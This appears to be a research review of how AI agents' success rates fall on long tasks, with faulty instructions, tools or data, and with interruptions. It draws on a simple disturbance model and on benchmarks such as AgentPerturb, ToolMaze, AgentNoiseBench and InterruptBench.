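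Some interruptions probably disrupt agents less than they disrupt people. Someone returning from a meeting has to remember where they were, while software can save an agent's whole record and reload it. But agents can miss changes that a person would probably notice. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that encountered a slow page and a pop-up, assumed it had reached one person's profile, and kept working in someone else's.

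### A simple model of disturbances

Suppose a job takes n steps. At each step there is a probability q that something disturbs the agent, such as a failed command, a moved file or a new message, and a probability r that the agent recovers if this happens. Let p₀ be its success rate on the same job without disturbances. (The q here is unrelated to the q in the earlier formula for overstatement.)

The agent gets through a step if nothing happens, with probability 1 − q, or if something happens and it recovers, with probability qr. Together these make 1 − q(1 − r). It has to get through all n steps, so:

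success = p₀(1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

The next table assumes that p₀ is 90% and q is 5%. These are invented inputs, as are the recovery rates.

| Steps | Runs with at least one disturbance | Success if r = 99% | Success if r = 90% | Success if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 50 | 92% | 88% | 70% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 86% | 55% | 7% |

All three agents would score 90% on a clean benchmark. On a 50-step job with disturbances, the agent that recovers from 90% of them would succeed 70% of the time, and the one that recovers from half would succeed 25% of the time. An agent would have to recover from about 98% of disturbances to succeed 85% of the time. Disturbances affect the success rate only through the product q(1 − r), so making them half as common would help as much as halving the share that the agent fails to recover from.

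The formula treats every step as independent, but some jobs are disturbed much more often than others. When the same number of disturbances is concentrated in fewer jobs, fewer jobs fail overall. If half the jobs had no disturbances and the other half had them at 10% of steps, the average would still be 5%, but the agent with 50% recovery would succeed 48% of the time instead of 25%.

Other kinds of dependence make things worse. *Beyond pass@1* argues that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so one failure makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that didn't notice a command had failed for lack of permission and kept issuing commands that depended on it. Recovery also takes extra steps, which increases n during the job and gives the agent more chances to be disturbed.

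### Does failure grow with length in this way?

Results for tasks of different lengths can test the shape of the formula, but they can't be used to estimate q and r for an office, because trouble in clean runs comes mostly from the agent's own mistakes.

If p₀ is 100%, the formula describes a constant failure rate, where the same share of the runs still on course fails at each step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant rate for METR's data, measuring length in human time instead of steps. At a constant rate, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in METR's 2025 data it was between a quarter and a sixth. Setting p₀ to 90%, so that some failures have nothing to do with length, gives a fifth, which is within that range.

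That is weak support, because METR didn't measure the two horizons separately. METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon on its fitted curve as h(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026.

Hamilton (2026) fitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The two assumptions give very different predictions for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. With Hamilton's typical value for agents, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% at a constant rate, but only 84% of six-minute tasks, compared with 93%.

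Zhao shows that such a curve can't establish that agents become safer as they work. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is low for some tasks and high for others. The agent fails nearly all the long tasks with high rates, so its remaining successes come from tasks with low rates, and the overall curve flattens. This explanation is plausible for METR's data because GPT-5 always completed some two-hour tasks and never completed others.

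Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls, and for several leading models the results suggested that it rises. However, this reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task.

Zhao then tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it failed. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems in two versions, a 24-step chain and a 48-step chain that began with the same 24 steps, with eight runs of each problem per version. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of Qwen's drop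 and about half of gpt-oss-20b's. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct halfway value and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

The chance of failing at a step depended on n, so multiplying short-task reliability would have overestimated success on the long task. The tests used arithmetic problems and two small models, so the effect may not be the same size for larger models doing agents' jobs.

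Studies of agents disagree about how success declines as tasks gain more parts. Wang and colleagues tested this with tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they added parts, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The formula instead gives the largest drop, in percentage points, at the beginning.

*Beyond pass@1* found that success rates level off as tasks get longer. Ten open models completed 76.3% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% of those up to half an hour, 50.5% of those up to two hours, and 52.1% of longer ones. As a rough comparison, if the success rate started at 76.3% and fell by the same proportion each hour, reaching 50.5% after one hour, it would be about 33% after two. The decline also varied by type of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software work fell from 0.90 to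 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while document work fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the failure rate accelerates as an agent takes more steps. Its projections are harder to interpret, because it starts from an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success after eight steps and 24% after a hundred. If each step had an independent 61% chance of success, only 2% of eight-step runs would succeed. Averaging over very different agents or tasks could produce the slower decline, for the reason Zhao gives.

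Some of the disagreement probably comes from measuring task length in different units, namely human minutes, subtasks and an agent's steps. Fithian showed that human minutes are an uneven guide to difficulty for AI. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open problem. Until such a theory exists, a company that wants to forecast with the formula would have to measure q and r on its own jobs, at their full length.

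## How far do scores fall when instructions, tools or data are faulty?

In most tests, agents complete fewer tasks when instructions, tools or data are faulty. They commonly lose between a fifth and a quarter of the score they get without faults, but some faults barely lower it and others cut it by more than nine tenths. Rabanser and colleagues provide good evidence to the contrary, having found that most models handled failing tools and changed formats almost perfectly.

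### Changing one thing at a time

If an agent fails a job in a disorderly office, the disorder may be to blame, or the agent may have been unable to do the job anyway. Researchers separate the two by comparing a clean run with a run that contains a perturbation, which is a deliberate change that leaves the task solvable. For the quarterly sales summary, the comparison would go like this:

1. Run the agent on the clean task and mark the result.
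2. Change one thing, for example by deleting the sentence that names the sales file.
3. Check that an agent could still succeed, perhaps by asking the manager which file to use.
4. Run the agent on the changed task with the same scaffold, limits and grader.
5. Do this for many tasks and compare the average scores.

Testers can measure the effect of faults without writing new tasks. For example, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath) adds unstable networks, server errors and altered pages to existing tests of web agents.

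The loss is the clean score minus the score on the changed tasks, expressed in percentage points or as a share of the clean score. A fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 20 points, or 25% of the clean score. A fall from 20% to 15% is also a 25% relative loss, but only five points. Relative losses allow comparisons between easy and hard benchmarks, but when the clean score is low, a difference of a few points changes them a lot.

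Because agents are inconsistent, a single pair of runs, one on the clean version of a task and one on the changed version, is weak evidence of the change's effect. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing either version. It will pass the clean version and fail the changed one in 21% of pairs. The reverse will happen equally often, so the average scores on the two versions will be about equal. But anyone who looks only at the pairs in which the agent passed the clean version and failed the changed one may wrongly blame the change.

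### AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications, and each attempt either passes or fails.

Each perturbation alters one of four things that the agent reads:

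- the user's request
- the procedure, meaning policies and notes on how to do the job
- the context, meaning earlier conversation and stored notes
- the tool contract, meaning the names and descriptions of the tools and the inputs they accept

The alteration removes information the agent needs, adds irrelevant material, or introduces an error. With four targets and three types of change, every task had 12 perturbed versions, so each model made 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

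An AI model wrote the alterations under fairly strict rules. For example, it could pad a request with at least 300 words of backstory or misspell a tool's name, but it couldn't change an amount or a date. A second model rejected any version that altered more than one target, changed the goal, made the task impossible or wouldn't run. If necessary information was missing, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

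| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
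| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

All ten models did worse on both benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if the changes had no effect. On APEX-Agents, scores fell by an average of 15.3 points. If an office's jobs were otherwise like these tasks and half of them contained one fault of this kind, the clean score would overstate the agents' success rate by between seven and eight points. The study doesn't estimate how common such faults are at work.

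A model's clean score was a poor guide to how much it would lose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and lost nearly half of it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores almost the same on a general index of ability, lost 4.4%. A model that lost little on one benchmark could lose much more on the other. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but more than a quarter of its score on Toolathlon. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant.

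The benchmarks also differed in which faults did the most harm among the five models with complete results for each type. On APEX-Agents, faulty procedures and irrelevant material were the most damaging, though several combinations were nearly as bad. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination. So a company can't assume that an agent that is good at ignoring irrelevant material will also notice when a request leaves something out.

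Some agents recovered but used much more text to do so. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more text on average to complete a perturbed task than a clean one. The median hardly changed, so the increase came from a few very long runs in which the agent got stuck in loops. A company charged by the amount of text would pay more even if the success rate stayed the same.

The losses for individual models are less certain than the averages, because each model attempted each version of a task only once. For example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1% on the perturbed Toolathlon tasks, but GLM-5.2's relative loss is 15 points larger only because it passed four clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max passed three. The Toolathlon results also cover only the 25 of 79 tasks for which every run finished within the researchers' computing budget, so the other tasks might have given different results.

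The alterations may also have lowered scores in unintended ways. APEX-Agents tasks come without any earlier conversation, so the AI model had to invent one before adding faults to it. Some of the drop attributed to faulty context may therefore come from the extra text itself. A model also checked the altered tasks, so a few may have become impossible or ambiguous without anyone noticing. Xu and colleagues didn't have people attempt the altered tasks, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

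### Faults that produce no error message

A silent fault is wrong information or a tool error that produces no error message. In the office example, the old version of the sales file is a silent fault because it opens normally but gives the wrong totals.

Xu and colleagues looked at silent faults by comparing 67 changes to the tools that Hunyuan-3-High could use:

| Change | Number of tests | Fall in success, in points |
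|---|---|---|
| False description of a tool | 19 | 21.1 |
| An option removed from a tool | 6 | 16.7 |
| A tool removed | 19 | 5.3 |
| A non-existent tool added | 23 | 4.3 |

According to one of the false descriptions, a tool for reading text files worked only with certain file types. An agent that relies on this description may never try the tool on the file it needs, so it would get no error to alert it to the mistake. By contrast, if an agent calls a non-existent tool, the call fails and the agent can try something else.

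That explanation is plausible, but it rests on few runs. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four runs out of 19, and the 4.3-point drop is a net loss of one out of 23. The groups also contained different tasks, and Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive only. An added tool might also do little harm simply because the agent has no reason to use it.

They also read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after passing the clean one. In 27 of these, the record contains no remark that a value or conclusion might be wrong. Two contain a passing doubt, and in the last the agent stated a problem clearly but then gave up without asking the user. None of the records contains any suspicion that someone had altered the agent's instructions, notes or tools. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later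 steps.

In one failed APEX-Agents run, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. Investors valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and it was paying 4.5 times the target's earnings of $466 million. The right answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The altered notes left out the 17.1, which still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is just the price of the acquisition. It didn't go back to the slides or ask for the missing number.

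The audit is good evidence that agents can fail in this way, but weaker evidence of how often they do. It covers only failures, so it leaves out any run in which the agent noticed the fault and recovered. Some of the failures may also have been unrelated to the perturbation, in which case the agent had no reason to suspect it.

The Toolathlon figures give some idea of how much ordinary variation there was. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven tasks in the clean runs. It failed 20 of the 84 altered versions of those tasks and passed about 64, which accounts for nearly all of its successes on the benchmark's 300 altered tasks. It almost never passed an altered version of a task it had failed in the clean run, so its results weren't very erratic across tasks. But a model that was unaffected by the changes and passed those seven tasks 76% of the time could produce the same figures. It would have about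 a 15% chance of passing all seven in the clean runs, so luck could explain many of the 20 failures.

The model's average score on APEX-Agents fell by 41 points, but only ten of the audited failures came from that benchmark. Most of the drop presumably came from runs that lost partial credit but didn't count as failures, and the audit didn't examine those runs.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compares visible and silent faults on the same tasks. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. Nine models attempted each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. A visible fault returns an error message, while a silent one returns a correctly formatted answer with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can be temporary,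 affecting only the first call to a tool, or permanent.

They ran the faulty tasks with a standard prompt, and again with one that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover from them. The table shows the success rates of two models.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
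| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the standard prompt, silent faults cut both models' success by around nine tenths, even when calling the tool again would have fixed the problem. The warning eliminated almost all of Claude's loss from visible temporary faults, so Claude evidently could recover from them but often didn't try to without the warning. The warning also helped with silent faults, but scores stayed far below those without faults.

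Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from the faults they met, whether or not they completed the task. Across all nine models, with the warning, agents recovered from 81% of visible temporary faults and 28% of silent ones. They recovered from 38% of visible permanent faults and 18% of silent ones. On average, the recovery rate was 37 percentage points higher for visible faults than for silent ones.

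Not all the models struggled with visible faults. Without any warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68.0% of the tasks with a visible temporary fault, compared with 69.8% of the clean tasks. The simplest quarter of ToolMaze's tasks offer no alternative tool, so a permanent fault in them is not a perturbation in the strict sense. The correct response is to stop, and the benchmark counts a sensible stop as a success.

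### Noisy conversations and cluttered screens

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, found an average loss similar to AgentPerturb's, but a different pattern of causes. They took common problems from records of real conversations between users and agents and added them to customer service tasks and search questions. Users gave vague or contradictory instructions, changed the subject or rambled. Tools crashed or returned incomplete, wrong, misleading or excessive information.

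The tests covered 24 models, mostly from 2025, and ran each task four times to reduce the effect of luck. On average, noise reduced scores by 20.8% of their clean level. Faulty tools did more harm than faulty requests. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the average success rate was about 64% in clean runs, 56% with noisy users and 42% with noisy tools. GPT-5.2 scored 81%, 72% and 61% under the same three conditions.

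Outright tool failures did more harm than incomplete answers or excess information. This conflicts with the idea that agents handle visible faults and miss silent ones, since an outright failure is the most visible kind. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a crashed tool leaves the agent with no facts to reason from, whereas a partial answer still gives it something to use. Among the user problems, contradictions did the most harm. Vagueness did little, probably because models are good at guessing what someone means.

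The kinds of problem in these tests are realistic, but they are probably more severe than in real use, so the losses are probably larger than real noise would cause. The researchers used an AI model to write the noise, and repeatedly adjusted the model's instructions to make OpenAI's o3 fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines tests of whether an agent succeeds repeatedly and whether it copes with reworded requests and tool faults. The tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with more than 25 tools. It reports that a single-run success rate overstates reliability by 20–40%, and that tool faults reduced performance more sharply than rewording did.

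The figures others quote from the study are smaller and don't obviously fit that order. Seven Mental's summary of *ReliabilityBench* gives a loss of 8.8% from altered requests, while tianpan.co (2026) puts the worst infrastructure fault, a limit on how often the agent may call a service, at 2.5% below the baseline. Faults could still have a steeper effect as they become more frequent. *ReliabilityBench* covers only two models and short tasks, as *Beyond pass@1* points out, so it can't show which kind of trouble is worse in general.

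Agents that operate a computer through its screen face other disturbances. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds nine everyday problems to each of the 369 desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, making 3,321 in all. The problems include pop-up windows, a changed screen resolution, subtitles from a video, overlapping windows, an accidental click, a lost network connection and a request to log in.

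In one reported example, an agent clicked on a pop-up although the button it needed was fully visible. In another, an accidental click opened a menu, and the agent turned to the menu and stopped creating the file it was working on. When the network was down, agents kept trying actions that couldn't work and used up their limit of only 15 steps.

The project's own page lists a drop of 5.47% for ordinary agents, much less than in the other benchmarks. If that figure is in percentage points, it could still be a large share of a low clean score. Some of the altered tasks may also be impossible, such as getting past a login page without the password. For those tasks, it would be more useful to measure whether the agent reports the problem, which a success rate doesn't show.

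### Several faults at once

The office in the earlier example had an ambiguous file, an outdated note and a changed request on the same job. Most of the experiments above introduce one fault at a time, so they can't show how such faults together affect scores.

If two faults each left an agent with 78% of its successes, and acted independently, the agent would keep 0.78 × 0.78, or 61%, of its clean score. The real loss could be smaller. Xu and colleagues found that different perturbations tend to harm the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.4, so a second fault would often affect a run that had already failed. The loss could also be larger if one fault removed the way to recover from another. For example, an agent can look up a figure missing from its notes, but not if it also believes, because of a false description, that the file containing the figure is unreadable.

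Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested combinations of faults in a game. The agent must collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only the squares near it. The game shows some squares incorrectly, moves sometimes fail, and dangers spread. Occasionally the game also moves the agent elsewhere or changes how much each action counts against it. With all these problems active, the best of five models won 50% of 50 games on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest.

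The main comparison has no games without disturbances, so these results show that the game is hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the disturbances. The researchers did test four disturbances separately, but with only five games per setting, so one win changes a score by 20 points. Some disturbances seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because this showed it more of the grid. With so few games, this could be a real effect or luck.

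*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) varies instruction quality and the tool failure rate together. With clean runs for comparison, this kind of design could show whether the two faults make each other worse.

### When faults make little difference

The best evidence that agents are robust comes from Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after they removed 24 with known errors.

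Their study defines 12 measures of reliability in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost. Predictability compares an agent's confidence with its actual success. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the breaches are, and the researchers keep this out of the overall score so that averaging can't hide a rare disaster. Robustness, the fourth group, compares scores with and without a disturbance:

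robustness = score with the disturbance ÷ clean score, up to a maximum of 1

On this scale, AgentPerturb's average results would be 0.78 for APEX-Agents and 0.74 for Toolathlon. Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness to three kinds of disturbance:

- **Tool faults:** a program made calls to tools fail at random, mostly with timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections.
- **Format changes:** dates, times and the names of data fields appeared in a different style, and tools returned their answers in a different structure.
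- **Rephrased instructions:** an AI model rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating how people type, with abbreviations, small mistakes and sentence fragments.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults on τ-bench and somewhat lower, but still high, on GAIA. They did similarly well with format changes. Scores are capped at 1, which can only make a model look less robust, so the cap doesn't explain the high scores. On GAIA, robustness showed no clear relationship with task difficulty.

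Rephrased instructions had a more varied effect. Most leading models handled them well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few actions to choose from, so it often takes the same action even after a slight misreading, while on GAIA a slight misreading can lead to a completely different web search. They find it counterintuitive that models recover from real technical failures but do worse with casual wording.

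This is almost the opposite of the pattern in AgentNoiseBench, where faulty tools did far more damage than faulty requests.

### Why do the results differ?

The choice of models explains little of the difference. Rabanser and colleagues included models as old as GPT-4 Turbo, so their better results don't come simply from testing newer ones. GPT-5.5 was also tested in ToolMaze, where it completed 70% of the clean tasks and an average of 31% of the faulty ones. The benchmarks don't explain the difference on their own either, since τ-bench and τ²-bench are closely related. Nor does the formula, because the robustness score is just another way of writing a relative loss.

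A better explanation is that agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study rarely met a tool fault. Their program started a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published code it then tried the call again up to three times before the agent saw anything. These attempts succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that returned a fault to the agent was therefore:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

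In a task with ten calls, about 19% of runs would contain at least one fault. If a fault cut the success rate by 22%, as the average perturbation did on APEX-Agents, the overall success rate would fall by only about 4%, and the robustness score would be 0.96. With 20 calls, the score would be about 0.92. In AgentPerturb, every perturbed run contained a fault. The two studies' results on tool faults could therefore both be correct, even if agents are equally fragile in both.

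The high scores are still evidence of some ability to recover. In a ten-call task, an agent that failed every time it met a fault would score 0.81, clearly below the scores near 1 on τ-bench. But recovery was easy in this test because the faults were temporary, and a repeated call had a 98% chance of getting a proper answer. In ToolMaze, agents recovered from visible faults more than twice as often when the faults were temporary as when they were permanent. The outright failures in AgentNoiseBench may have lowered scores so much because they lasted longer, although that is a guess.

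About 90% of the faults in Rabanser and colleagues' test were visible error messages. The rest were partial, garbled or empty answers, most of which an agent would probably notice. At the test's fault rates, an agent received one of these answers in about one call in 500. The study therefore provides almost no information about silent faults, which caused the largest losses in ToolMaze.

Agents did well with changed formats even though these affected every run, probably because the changes left all the information in place. A departure at "2:00 PM" is the same as one at 14:00, and an agent can work with either. The damaging changes in AgentPerturb removed something the agent needed, buried it in irrelevant text or replaced it with something misleading. Current agents seem to be good at reading unfamiliar formats and much worse at noticing that a necessary fact is missing or false.

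Their predictability results are similar. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they have hardly improved at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some of the newest models are worse at it. An agent that can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones will also find it hard to notice when a tool has given it bad data.

Which set of results applies to a workplace depends on the faults that occur there. Software often retries failed calls automatically, so brief outages at work may resemble the ones Rabanser and colleagues simulated and do as little harm. Retrying doesn't help with an outdated sales file, because the file opens without an error every time.

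## What happens when an agent is interrupted or its instructions change midway?

Coding agents complete fewer tasks when other work interrupts them. In the best-controlled test, seven agents scored on average a quarter lower when they had to switch between unfinished jobs than when they worked without interruption. It is less clear how much worse agents do when a user changes the request partway through, because the main test of this never gave them the full request at the start for comparison.

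Faulty files and instructions are there when the agent begins. An interruption comes later, when the agent has already made plans, filled in forms and drawn conclusions, some of which may now be wrong. Four kinds could affect the quarterly sales summary:

| Interruption | Example | What tests show |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the request | The board wants the northern region split in two | Agents often fail to adapt, but the cost of the change is unknown |
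| The outside world changes | Finance corrects the sales file after the agent has read it | Agents struggle, but few tests include a fair comparison |
| Other work diverts the agent | A colleague asks for an invoice | One fair comparison, on programming, found a clear loss |
| The run stops and resumes later | The computer restarts overnight | Good records make resuming easier, but the cost of stopping is unknown |

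### A user who changes the request

InterruptBench, from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), tests six models on 165 tasks on five websites, among them an online shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as a first request and a later message that together mean the same as the original. Each task has one version in which the message adds a missing detail, one in which it corrects a mistake, and one in which it withdraws a requirement. The test goes like this:

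1. The agent works on the first request until it finishes, and the testers count its actions.
2. The testers replay those actions and stop 60% of the way through, for example after 12 actions out of 20.
3. They insert the user's message, and the agent continues from there.
4. A program marks the result against the final request.

In one map task, the user wants to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then says the trip starts at Randyland, a local museum. In a failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent reported the difference for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point, recalculated both routes and then compared the times. The failure is much like a silent fault because the map shows plausible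 times for the old route.

Zou and colleagues also measured how quickly agents adapted, as the share of tasks they completed within a given number of actions after the message. When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks after ten actions and 55% after 30. The other models levelled off at about the same point, so more actions would probably not have helped them much.

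The next table compares runs with the message and runs without it for two of the models.

| Message | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with | DeepSeek-V3.1, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 13% → 55% | 12% → 30% |
| Corrects a mistake | 2% → 54% | 2% → 26% |
| Withdraws a requirement | 30% → 52% | 16% → 30% |

Interruptions seem to help enormously only because the benchmark marks uninterrupted agents against the final request, even though they never receive the interrupting message. An agent that correctly compares the times from downtown Pittsburgh fails because nobody told it about Randyland.

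The same problem affects another test with up to three messages per task. Opus completed 5.45% of the tasks with no messages, 21.21% with one, 36.36% with two and 41.82% with three. Each message gave it more of the information it needed. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed only one fewer of the 165 tasks with three messages than with two, though Zou and colleagues interpret this as later updates interfering with earlier ones.

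To measure how much an interruption lowers an agent's score, testers would have to compare its score when it gets the full request at the start with its score when part of the request arrives midway. Opus's 55% with a detail added midway would be a ten-point drop if it completed 65% of the tasks with the full request, but no drop if it completed 55%. The study doesn't report a run with the full request given at the start, and a score from elsewhere would be a fair substitute only if the model, scaffold and limits were the same.

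The closest available evidence comes from varying when the message arrives. An agent told of a change after 20% of its work has less to undo than one told after 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 47% of tasks with the early message and 42% with the late one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 30% to 24%. Opus improved from 47% to 57%, perhaps because it made better use of the work it had already done. A later message therefore seems to lower the completion rates of only some models, by a few percentage points. Even the early message is an interruption, though, so this comparison has no uninterrupted baseline. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 aren't usable here, because several of their rows exactly repeat those of other models.

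Some results suggest that a message sent midway can make an agent fail. Opus passed 50 tasks without being told that the user had withdrawn a requirement, but failed six of them when it was told. Mistral passed 21 without the message and failed ten of those with it. Agents are inconsistent, so they might have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt even without the message. Opus's 50 passes also suggest that many of the messages weren't essential, although the designers meant all of them to be.

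Interrupted agents took about as many actions as uninterrupted ones when the interrupting message added a detail, but some wrote more. Haiku produced 44% more text on average, mostly in runs that failed with or without the interruption. The study's discussion reports that Haiku needed almost seven extra actions to turn a failure into a success, but in the study's table that figure is for three tasks that went from success to failure. Tasks that went from failure to success took about two fewer actions.

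### Interrupting a model while it reasons

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics and programming problems, not agents that use tools. The researchers changed a detail in each problem, let the model begin reasoning, and then inserted a correction that restored the original problem. This let them compare the model's score with its score when it had the original problem from the start.

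Accuracy fell by up to 60% when a correction to the problem came late. Many models treated the correction as a possible mistake and kept working from the old version. In one programming problem, the correction changed the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1. The model reread the original statement and went back and forth over which version was right. This pattern accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after corrections that came 30% of the way through.

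Adding a short note after the correction, written as if the model had verified that the correction came from the user, eliminated the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. Even without the note, models did better when the correction came as a separate message from the user than when it appeared in the middle of their own reasoning. Agents normally receive new instructions as separate messages, so they may doubt those instructions less often than these models did.

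Wu and colleagues also interrupted models by telling them to hurry. Some models stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. When the researchers forced models to stop reasoning and answer, the answers were sometimes ten times longer than usual because the models continued reasoning inside them, for instance in code comments. Stopping a model early may therefore save less time than expected. Most of the models tested were small and open, since the companies behind closed models don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

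### When the world changes during the work

In many simulated environments, nothing happens until the agent acts. *ARE* (2025) gives the example of Vending-Bench, a vending business simulation where time passes only when the agent does something and all new events arrive together each morning. In Gaia2, a benchmark that runs on the software described in *ARE*, time keeps passing while the model thinks.

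*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) sets agents tasks on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. In one task, the user is meeting a friend to view a property, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In another, the agent must message several colleagues, then order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes.

| Tasks | GPT-5, high reasoning | Claude 4 Sonnet |
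|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a long series of actions | 69.2% | 57.9% |
| Adapting to new events | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Acting on time | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Acting on time, if thinking takes no simulated time | 34.4% | 26.7% |

The first two rows cover different tasks, and those in the second may be harder for other reasons, so the gap between the rows doesn't measure how much new events hurt performance. The last two rows cover the same tasks. GPT-5 passed none of them when the clock ran during its reasoning and about a third when it didn't. With the clock running, it did better with minimal reasoning, passing 5.2%. The harm from slow reasoning wouldn't show up in an environment that waits for the agent. These models date from 2025, and faster ones may miss fewer deadlines.

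Gaia2 also has a set of tasks with irrelevant events, such as spam emails. It adds tool failures to the same runs, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the distractions.

*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence between questions. Its 12 simulated workplaces contain messages and files that contradict each other. For example, a colleague writes that an outage lasted four minutes, while the monitoring log records 47. The agent has to revise its earlier conclusions when new evidence arrives, such as an audit showing that a repair was incomplete.

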